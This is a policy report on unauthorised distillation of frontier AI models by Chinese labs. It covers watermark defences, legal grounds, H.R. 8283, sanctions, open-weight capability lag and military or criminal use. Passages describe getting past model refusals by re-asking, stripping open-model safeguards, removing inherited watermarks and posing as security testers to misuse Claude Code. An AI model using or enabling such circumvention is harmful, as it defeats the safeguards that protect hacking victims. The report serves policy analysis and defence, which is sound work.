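A watermark does not prevent copying, but it may help to prove it afterwards. In a common design, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, with a new division at each position in the text. The model slightly favours green tokens. Readers notice nothing, but the developer can count the green tokens and compare the total with what chance would produce:

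z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ))

G is the number of green tokens, T the total number of tokens and γ the share of the vocabulary that is green. With half the vocabulary green, 200 tokens of ordinary text should contain about 100 green ones. If there are 130, z is about 4.2, and fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary texts of that length would score that high by chance.

A student trained on such text may pick up the same slight preference. It is usually weaker, but the developer can compensate by testing more text. If only 52 per cent of the student's tokens are green, 10,000 tokens give a z of 4. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports that testers with access to the student's weights could detect the training with high confidence even when only 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked.

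That result applies when the copier does nothing about the mark. Gu and colleagues found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2024) that student models lost a learned watermark after further training on normal text. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), Pan and colleagues tested three ways of deliberately removing an inherited watermark. Two eliminated it, and one of those also kept what the student had learned.

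A watermark that only slightly favours certain words has little effect on honest users, but a student model trained on the text is also less likely to pick it up. Watermarks work poorly on text that allows little choice of words, such as a short program or a numerical answer, and much of what copiers want is text like this. Detecting a watermark in a student model does not show who collected the text, because the student's developer may have found it on public web pages.

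### Conversations bought from honest customers

A copier can buy a model's outputs from a legitimate customer instead of requesting them from the model. A company that uses an AI model to write software or answer its customers' questions builds up thousands of records of those outputs, which it could sell. Identity checks and classifiers would find nothing wrong, because the company was using the model for a genuine purpose and sending varied requests at ordinary times. The copying happens later, on computers that the developer can't see.

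Jiang notes that Vicuna, an early imitation of ChatGPT, was openly trained in 2023 on 70,000 conversations that users had shared on the website ShareGPT. Anthropic says that requests to Moonshot's Kimi models were secretly forwarded to Claude, including one from a user Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military. Such requests come from real people, so they would not have the repetitive structure of a distillation campaign. Anthropic's claim does not establish whether Moonshot trained on the answers.

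Many second-hand records will be too easy, repetitive or irrelevant for the copier, because the original customers chose the questions. The records also lack any reasoning that the developer hid. A watermark would remain in the text, so it is one of the few defences that could still work after the records are sold.

### Is it enough to make copying slower and more expensive?

All these defences face the same difficulty, because an answer that is useful to a customer is also an example a student model can learn from. Jiang found that rewording failed because it kept the answer correct and preserved its meaning, which was what both the customer and the copier wanted. This is an experimental finding, and other models might behave differently. Protection works best where the two want different things, as when a customer needs only a finished program and the copier wants the reasoning behind it.

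Developers can reply that they do not need perfect protection. The Pentagon's anti-tamper policy also accepts delay as a goal, because a secret only has to last until the weapon is obsolete. *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain and how much computing power the copier has. Reducing the supply of outputs should therefore make the copy worse, or at least delay it.

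The size of the effect depends on what the copier needs. Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax. A 90 per cent reduction would have left 1.3 million, and a 99 per cent reduction 130,000. Either cut could ruin a plan to cover many subjects, but a selective copier might still have enough. Raoof and colleagues improved an agent model substantially with 100,000 records, and s1 used only 1,000 examples.

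Higher costs alone would probably not deter a large company. At the list price used earlier, 32 billion tokens of Claude's output would cost about $480,000. If the defences made a copier buy 10 to 100 times as much text to get the same useful material, the bill would be $4.8 million to $48 million, well below the hundreds of millions needed to build a leading system. Delay may matter more, because a copier who has to replace banned accounts every few hours and throw away spoiled answers could spend months on what once took weeks. By then the developer may have released a better model.

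But one developer's defences can delay a copier only while no comparable model is easier to reach. Z.AI allegedly switched to another American model, which suggests that each developer's protection depends partly on its rivals' defences. Open-weight models limit the delay further, since a copier can train its own model on their outputs, including their full reasoning, without needing an account.

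## Can law, sanctions and diplomacy stop copying?

A copier blocked by one AI developer can collect answers from another developer's model. Law and sanctions could, in principle, apply to the copier whichever model it used, but so far they have hardly been tried. No court appears to have ruled on whether unauthorised distillation of a language model is illegal, and by late November 2026 the United States had threatened sanctions over it but had not imposed any.

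### What existing law forbids

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* notes. A developer that wants to sue a copier therefore has to find something wrong with how the copier got the model's answers. The table lists the main grounds for suing under American law.

| Law | What it forbids | Whom it reaches | What the accuser must prove |
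|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Using answers to train a competing model | Whoever accepted the terms | A valid agreement, a breach and usually a loss |
| Copyright | Copying protected text | Anyone who copies it | Ownership of the text |
| Trade-secret law | Acquiring valuable secrets by improper means | The taker, and anyone who knowingly uses the secret | Secrecy, reasonable protection and improper means |
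| Computer-misuse law | Entering a computer without authorisation | The intruder | That the computer was off limits to the intruder |
| Economic espionage law | Stealing trade secrets for a foreign government | People and companies that prosecutors can bring to court | The theft, and intent or knowledge that the government would benefit |

A developer's most obvious claim against a copier is for breach of its terms of service, but these bind only those who agreed to them. If a reseller opened the account, the company that trained on the model's answers may never have accepted the terms. The developer also needs a court that can make the copier pay. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so an American court has some power over it. Enforcing a judgment against a company with no assets outside China would depend on Chinese courts, which have recognised few American judgments.

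The terms may not be enforceable anyway. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argued in 2024 that developers are trying to license something they probably don't own. They thought bans on building competing models were especially weak. That year a federal court in California dismissed a claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that collected X users' posts. The court reasoned partly that X could not use a contract to create a private version of copyright over other people's writing.

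A developer could enforce copyright against people who never signed a contract, but only if it owned the copyright in its model's answers. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt does not normally give someone enough control over the result to be its author. Later that year, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court confirmed that American copyright requires a human author. Nobody, therefore, probably owns the copyright in most of a language model's answers, and OpenAI's terms give any rights that do exist to the customer. A Chinese court might help the developer even less. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated picture but awarded it to the person who wrote the prompts, who in a distillation case would be the copier.

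Trade-secret law generally allows people to take apart a product they obtained lawfully. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, reverse engineering is not an improper means of learning a secret, and European and Chinese rules have similar exceptions. Someone who buys a drone can therefore measure it and build another, unless a patent or contract forbids this. But the US act does treat misrepresentation as improper, so someone who distils an AI model through accounts opened under false names is easier to sue than someone who asks the same questions under their own name.

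The developer would still have to identify the secret. It sells answers to the public, so a single answer can hardly be secret, although hidden reasoning might be. The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a case about life insurance quotes. Anyone could get a free quote from Compulife's website, but a hacker used a program to collect more than 43 million. A federal appeals court held that taking so many could be improper even though each quote was public. However, Compulife had already compiled the database behind those quotes, whereas a language model writes its answers on request. A court could decide that a distiller had bought new text and taken no existing secret.

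The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer did not violate the Act when he searched a database he was allowed to use, even though his purpose was forbidden. A paying customer who breaks a developer's rule about training is in much the same position. The legal case against a copier is stronger if the developer has already banned them. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court ruled against a company that kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. Distillers who replace banned accounts with new ones are doing something similar. Prosecutors could also charge a copier with fraud for using stolen payment cards, without bringing charges over the distillation itself.

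Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, someone who steals a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can go to prison for up to 15 years. Toner told the senators that Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, was the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the act. He lived in California, where the authorities could arrest him. The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an engineer in Hangzhou is unlikely to face arrest unless they travel abroad.

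Stealing a model's weights would clearly break most of these laws, because a developer's private file is a secret and taking it usually means breaking into a computer or betraying an employer. The main difficulty in such cases is catching the thief.

### Patents and contracts between hostile states

Patents do even less to restrain a foreign military. A patent applies only in the country that granted it. Its owner also has to publish how the invention works, so governments prefer to keep military inventions secret. American law lets the federal government use a patented invention without permission, though the owner can claim compensation. World trade rules on intellectual property also make an exception for a country's essential security interests. The United States has openly copied Iran's Shahed-136 drone, and Iran has no realistic way to challenge this in court.

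Agreements between friendly governments can fail too. Russia and China signed one in 2008 to protect intellectual property in their arms trade. In 2019 Rostec, Russia's state arms conglomerate, complained of 500 cases of unauthorised copying abroad over 17 years and accused China of copying its aircraft and air-defence systems. Russia had kept selling weapons to China between 2008 and 2019, presumably because it thought the sales were worth the risk of copying.

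### The White House memorandum and H.R. 8283

The American government set out its policy on distillation in NSTM-4, a memorandum that the White House science office sent to the heads of departments and agencies on 23 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). The office accused foreign entities, mainly based in China, of industrial-scale distillation but named no company, as Defense One (2026) noted. The government promised to tell American developers who was copying them and how, to help them coordinate their defences and to develop best practices with them. It also promised to "explore a range of measures" against foreign copiers. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) points out that none of this penalised anyone.

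Congress was working on a bill with more force. H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, was introduced on 15 April by the Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar. It defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to develop or improve another model. As introduced, the bill covers extraction that meets any one of these conditions:

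- It gets round technical, contractual or other controls on access.
- It uses false or unauthorised credentials.
- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to train another model.

A breach of contract would therefore be enough, even if the copier had used its real name and paid for every answer. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of its requests, the kind of evidence Anthropic used against the Chinese companies. The bill protects only American-owned models, so it would not apply to an American company that distilled a Chinese model.

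Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, officials would have to identify the copiers and the foreign networks that supply them with accounts. The State Department would publish the copiers' names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". A government committee would vote on whether to put offenders on the Entity List. As introduced, the bill requires this vote only for attacks identified after the first assessment, so a company that stopped in time could avoid it. The president could also freeze offenders' American assets and forbid Americans to do business with them, but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because the president could offer to withhold sanctions if offenders changed their behaviour.

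The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on 22 April. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment containing the bill's text, but the bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. Its best remaining chance was the annual defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December that congressional leaders had agreed to add three other bills to the defence bill, all concerning chips or chipmaking machines. If H.R. 8283 does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

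Other lawmakers introduced a bill in October that would have NIST, the government's standards institute, work with industry to define distillation attacks and publish voluntary standards for stopping them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The bill would impose no penalties, so it would avoid most of the legal difficulties but give copiers no new reason to stop.

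### Threats of sanctions

In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Claude Fable 5 to build its K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Moonshot attributed K3's performance to its own changes to the model's architecture. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when covert, industrial-scale distillation becomes intellectual-property theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

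Bessent did not say where that line was, and the courts have not drawn it. The government may not need a court ruling, because it can put a company on the Entity List if it has reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American national security or foreign policy, without proving that the company stole anything. A 2023 law, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, requires sanctions for some serious thefts of trade secrets, but to use it the government would have to decide that distillation takes a trade secret.

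On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They called for action in five areas:

- building American alternatives to Chinese open-weight models
- finding out which models American organisations are running
- sharing information about threats and strengthening defences
- imposing costs on illicit extraction
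- setting durable rules and working with allies

Only the fourth is directly about punishing copiers. The first responds to the committees' finding that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best. Sanctions would not give those companies a better product at the same price.

No company appears to have been listed or sanctioned for distillation by the end of November. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about this on 17 November, officials referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's. Several Chinese AI organisations are on the Entity List for other reasons. The United States added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in March 2025 because officials judged that it had developed AI models and chips for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The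 academy said the decision had no factual basis. Z.AI had been added that January, also on military grounds. The listing of Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026 concerned chips. Alibaba is on a separate Pentagon list of Chinese military companies, as Lau and colleagues note, but not as a penalty for distillation.

### Talks with Beijing

American diplomats began raising distillation with other governments soon after the White House memorandum. Just Security says that on 24 April the State Department reportedly told them to warn their counterparts about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message.

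At the Chengdu talks in July, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that collecting American models' answers could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft, people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The Chinese officials said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in September.

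Presidents Trump and Xi were expected to meet at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. No agreement on distillation appears to have come out of it.

In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online for commercial gain. The United States had already charged five Chinese military officers with hacking and was preparing sanctions, a threat that probably helped to produce the agreement. The security company FireEye found that Chinese intrusions had fallen considerably by 2016, but the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement. The agreement did not settle the problem for long, and by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

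The United States and China agreed in 2015 that hacking for profit was wrong, but they do not agree about distillation, so a narrower deal against false identities and stolen payment cards seems more realistic. China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, may offer a basis for one. It forbids businesses to obtain or use another business's lawfully held data through fraud or by bypassing technical protection. It is unclear whether a Chinese court would apply this to answers from a model that is not sold in China, but a case would test Beijing's stated willingness to act.

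### Would sanctions deter copiers?

Just Security argues that Chinese developers gain a great deal from distillation at little cost, and that only the government can make it expensive enough to stop them. Whether sanctions deter a company depends on how likely it thinks they are, as well as on their size. If distillation saved a company $50 million and the company thought it had a 10 per cent chance of being sanctioned, the sanctions would have to cost it more than $500 million to outweigh the gain.

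Being put on the Entity List may do only limited harm to a Chinese AI developer. The leading American developers already refuse to serve China, and chip export rules apply to Chinese companies whether or not they are listed. A listing also doesn't forbid anyone to use the company's models. An asset freeze would do more harm, because it could cut a company off from American payment services, cloud providers and customers. It would hurt a company that sells abroad, such as Alibaba, more than one that works mainly in China.

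If Anthropic is right, Z.AI tried to distil Fable 5 in 2026 despite being listed, so a listing does not physically stop distillation. But the government had listed Z.AI for military reasons, and giving up distillation would not have removed it from the list, so its case is a poor test of whether a conditional threat would work. In September, months after NSTM-4 and weeks after Bessent's warning, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, though many of them may have come before the warnings. The same article's sources attributed recent delays at Z.AI and Moonshot to technical safeguards, and expected the new chip rule to cause further delays. This is better evidence for safeguards and the chip rule than any yet available for sanctions.

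Chinese retaliation for sanctions could also harm businesses that have nothing to do with distillation. During the trade dispute of early 2025, China imposed duties on American goods and opened a competition investigation into Google. Chinese law also allows the government to freeze the assets of companies it sanctions. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell their models in China, so retaliation would probably fall on other American companies.

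H.R. 8283 might also harm researchers. As introduced, it defines "entity of concern" to include any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, wherever they live. A Canadian university group that broke a developer's terms by training a small model on its answers could therefore end up on the public list. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports a proposal to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to protect open-source development and safety research. That would be much closer to what officials say they object to.

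Weak attribution makes mistakes more likely. The same article warns that the public list could rest on AI companies' own claims, and reports a call for a public summary of the evidence behind every accusation. The bill as introduced forbids officials to publish a company's confidential information without its permission, so a company that accused a laboratory could stop outsiders from checking its evidence by refusing permission. Just Security expects the bill's regular reports to help by showing how much each laboratory depends on distillation, which is not yet clear from the public record. The reports could show this only if officials gathered evidence beyond what the American developers gave them.

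### Can competitors share information about copiers?

Developers could attribute copying more easily if they pooled what they know, since a reseller may use several companies' models at once. But they are competitors, and American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging the internet addresses of fraudulent accounts would probably be lawful, but agreeing to refuse the same customers would be riskier, especially if some of those customers were building rival models.

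The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, has already arranged some information sharing. Bloomberg reported in April that uncertainty over antitrust rules was limiting it. In a Just Security article, the Law Reform Institute argues that narrow exchanges would survive a legal challenge but that cautious company lawyers will slow them down. The institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance.

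In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats, and in 2015 Congress protected such sharing by statute. That law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. Just Security proposes the same two steps for sharing information about distillation. They would cost little and would not depend on China's cooperation, but a carelessly written exemption could let the largest developers act together against smaller ones.

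### Models that people have already downloaded

Neither an injunction nor sanctions can recall an open-weight model. The House committees compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove that equipment from American networks. A model is harder to find and remove than a radio on a tower, because anyone who downloads it can alter it, rename it and put it in another product. Thousands of copies would still work even if a court later ruled that the developer had trained the model illegally.

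Punishing the developer could create legal trouble for people who already use its model. Just Security warns that an asset freeze would raise hard questions for American companies that build products on Chinese models, even where the licence allows almost any use. The government could reduce the disruption by giving these companies general permission to continue or time to switch. It might also have to defend the restriction in court, because the law behind such sanctions, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, exempts "informational materials". In 2020 federal courts relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on the video app TikTok. Courts have not decided whether the exemption also covers published model weights.

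## How far behind are the copies, and who ends up using them?

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so the capability of published models matters. Researchers usually measure it by comparing open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is a reasonable guide to how far copies are behind the originals, because the strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from Zhipu (also called Z.AI), Moonshot and DeepSeek, all of which American agencies accuse of unauthorised distillation. The guide is imperfect because an open-weight model may involve little distillation, and a distilled model may stay closed.

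### How many months behind?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient because Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of its data and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of them. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher than the closed model's, the lag rose to six months.

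Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it was released in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so on the scores alone K2.6 was at least five months behind. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the lenient test can match K2.6 with a later model. Epoch also found that closed models led by eight points on average. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which were released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure may therefore understate how far behind the open models are.

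*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It puts the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On a set of 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, in a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few such networks.

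The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the US standards institute NIST, also tested GLM-5.2. It judged the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag for another Chinese model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate. It used a different composite score and found GLM-5.2 level with a closed model only 3.4 months older. On that score, however, GLM-5.2 had 51 points and the best closed model had 60.

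Zhipu announced a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October finding that GLM-5.3 led all open-weight models in hacking and matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

| Evaluator | Date (2026) | Open-weight models | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
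| Epoch AI | May | The best on each day | General | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| yaroslavvb | June | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The evaluators used different tests, so the table does not show whether the lag grew or shrank during the year.

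### Why benchmarks can mislead

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ by almost a factor of two depending on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares when closed and open models first reached given scores on 17 benchmarks. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several of these scores in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 reached them 4.3 months later, in January 2025. Open models were recently four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. The most likely reason is that some developers train on the public questions or tune their models to do well on them.

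The lag may be even longer in ordinary work, which resembles neither kind of benchmark, though this is only speculation in the LessWrong analysis. Closed developers also hold back some of their best models, and Epoch can't score a model that too few people have tested. Lambert, the Olmo 3 researcher, wrote in Interconnects that a popular composite score probably misrepresented the frontier. He expected open models to stay close in programming, where public code and automatic checks make training easier.

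Other errors make the lag look longer than it is. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through independent hosting companies, whose faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, which may have helped its models reach high scores early. Evaluators also tend to test more closed models than open ones, so a closed model is more likely to reach a given score early by luck. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open models slightly because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

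All these estimates measure the age of the closed models that today's open models match. They don't predict how long open models will take to match today's closed ones, so a sudden jump by a closed model affects this kind of average only after an open model has caught up with it.

It is also uncertain whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The LessWrong analysis found that it was smallest in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and grew afterwards. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, reports a similar pattern in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, which puts the gap between American and Chinese models on Epoch's index at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. A later comparison puts Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 158. According to Global Times, CNBC reported in November 2026 that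 limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

Copies can matter more over time even if they stay equally far behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's business grow. A user who needs only the level of ability that leading models had last winter loses little by using a model that is six months behind.

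### How much of the catching up is due to copying?

No published study appears to isolate the effect of unauthorised distillation on the lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes the most careful attempt to separate the possible causes. It starts from the fact that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A company that spends so much less has to use its computing more efficiently to keep up, and a source of efficiency closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

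Independent research probably doesn't meet that condition. Chinese laboratories have made real inventions, and a shortage of chips gives them a reason to try risky ideas for saving computing power. But testing most new ideas requires large experiments, and the richer companies can run more of them. Lambert nevertheless thinks skill is the simplest explanation for Zhipu's results. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), he points out that the company dates from 2019 and that its GLM series, begun in 2021, is one of the oldest lines of language models.

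Published research spreads quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months. But American companies also read Chinese papers, so both sides gain. Hiring also spreads knowledge in both directions and may favour the Americans, since junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for prices.

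Distillation is different because it mostly benefits the company with the weaker model. Epoch tentatively estimates that it lets a laboratory reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing, though not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of the same size with a sixth of the training text, but other methods contributed to this, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on the effect of distillation. The saving also depends on the size of the model being trained. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the one with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 per cent on a mathematics competition, against R1's 79.8, but the one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9.

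About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil R1. Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, an average of about 7,700 for each of its alleged exchanges. That much data could certainly have improved a model's later training, but how much it improved MiniMax's is unknown.

Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic claimed that the American lead would have been six to nine months longer without distillation. At the rate methods improved between 2012 and 2023, that much progress would roughly halve the computing needed for the same performance. The leading developers also use more computing each year, so the extra months would be equivalent to a larger saving than that. Chhabra's claim is therefore compatible with Epoch's guess, but neither comes from a controlled comparison.

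### An experiment that could separate the causes

Zhipu could run a nearly ideal one. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", meaning the stages after pretraining. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, which points to original work. But post-training is also where a developer would add another model's answers, and Anthropic alleges that Zhipu tried to distil Fable 5 while developing GLM-5.3. Zhipu's statement therefore does not rule out copying.

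Zhipu's engineers could measure the total effect of the American outputs by repeating the post-training without them and comparing the result with the original model. They could then repeat it again, replacing the American outputs with an equal number of examples from Zhipu's own models, and compare that result with the original to see how much a stronger teacher adds. They would need to run each version several times because results vary by chance. They would also need private tests written after the training data was complete.

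The difference could then be converted into months of progress. Closed models gained about one point a month on Epoch's index between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so if a model scored four points lower without the American outputs, those outputs would have put it about four months ahead. Outsiders could run the same test on a smaller scale with Olmo 3, whose developers published their data and code, but the result might differ for a model the size of GLM-5.3.

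### What the Chinese military has done with commercial models

Chinese military researchers have used foreign models without copying them. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Academy of Military Science, had fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. They called the result ChatBIT and intended it to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta had published Llama's weights but forbade military use. The researchers did not say whether anyone in the armed forces had adopted ChatBIT.

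Military buyers later turned to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders issued that year by People's Liberation Army (PLA) units that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. Researchers at a university in Xi'an claimed that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. The state arms company Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek. Tenders show what units wanted to buy, and papers and trade displays show what people say they built, but none of this proves that the models were used in an operation.

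SCSP found documented state use and research involving DeepSeek and Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot. In the documented cases, the Chinese state used models that Chinese companies had published. Outputs from American models may have helped to train them, in which case the military benefited indirectly from copying. SCSP also says that benchmark scores alone cannot show whether gains came from copying or from Chinese engineering.

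Zhipu has drawn the most serious suspicion. It was already on the Entity List on military grounds, though it said that decision had no factual basis. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party devote an annex of their November 2026 report to Zhipu and the PLA's Cyberspace Force. China created the force in 2024 to run military operations in computer networks, so it would have an obvious use for a model that is good at hacking. A contract between Zhipu and the force would be stronger evidence than a research paper, but to show that the model had been used in operations, investigators would need traces of it from an intrusion.

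The best evidence that a Chinese state group has used AI in its operations concerns a closed American model rather than a copy. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The hackers had opened accounts and pretended to be testing security, and Anthropic could close those accounts once it noticed. China says it opposes all hacking.

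### Why criminals have no need to copy

Criminals can download open-weight models. GLM-5.2's licence allows almost any use, and nobody checks who the user is. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, as saying that attackers could now use GLM-5.2 to write phishing emails and fraud scripts on their own machines. Previously, many of them bought stolen API keys or models made specially for criminals.

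The House committees estimate that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Removing them may be unnecessary. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the requests for help with hacking or with biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but testers got past the refusals by asking again.

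Zhipu was more careful with GLM-5.3. It delayed publishing the weights by two weeks, trained the model to refuse malicious requests and at first gave only selected security companies access to the most sensitive features, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The delay gave defenders some time, but Zhipu could not enforce any of these limits on people who had downloaded the weights.

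Running such a model still takes expensive equipment. According to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*, GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights. At one byte each, they would fit on one server with eight H200 chips. The server would cost $320,000 at an assumed $40,000 per chip. Renting one at an assumed $3 per chip-hour would cost about $580 a day, which a criminal gang could afford. Rounding each weight to fit in half a byte would roughly halve both costs.

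Smaller models can run on a home computer's graphics card, and Epoch found in August 2025 that such models were a year or less behind the best models. A criminal can also pay a hosting company to run a large model. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models. The hosting company could watch for misuse, but a banned customer could use the same model through another company.

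### The breaches in South Korea

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within a few days. The House committees call this an early warning. Citing public reports, they say the attacker used an open-source tool from China, powered by a DeepSeek model, that automates penetration testing (authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses).

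If those reports are right, the attacker copied nothing, but used a tool published by one Chinese developer and a model published by another. The committees repeat what others reported and present no technical investigation of their own. It is also unclear how much the model contributed, since a skilled attacker might have broken into the same banks with conventional tools. Investigators could find out by recovering the tool's logs and checking which steps the model chose and which a person had to correct.

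### Did Zhipu match Mythos Preview in building exploits?

The House committees make a stronger claim about GLM-5.3. They write that an unnamed American developer reported in September that the model could build complete exploits by itself about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner does not want. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described Anthropic's model on 7 April, and Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If the claim is correct, Zhipu caught up in a little over four months.

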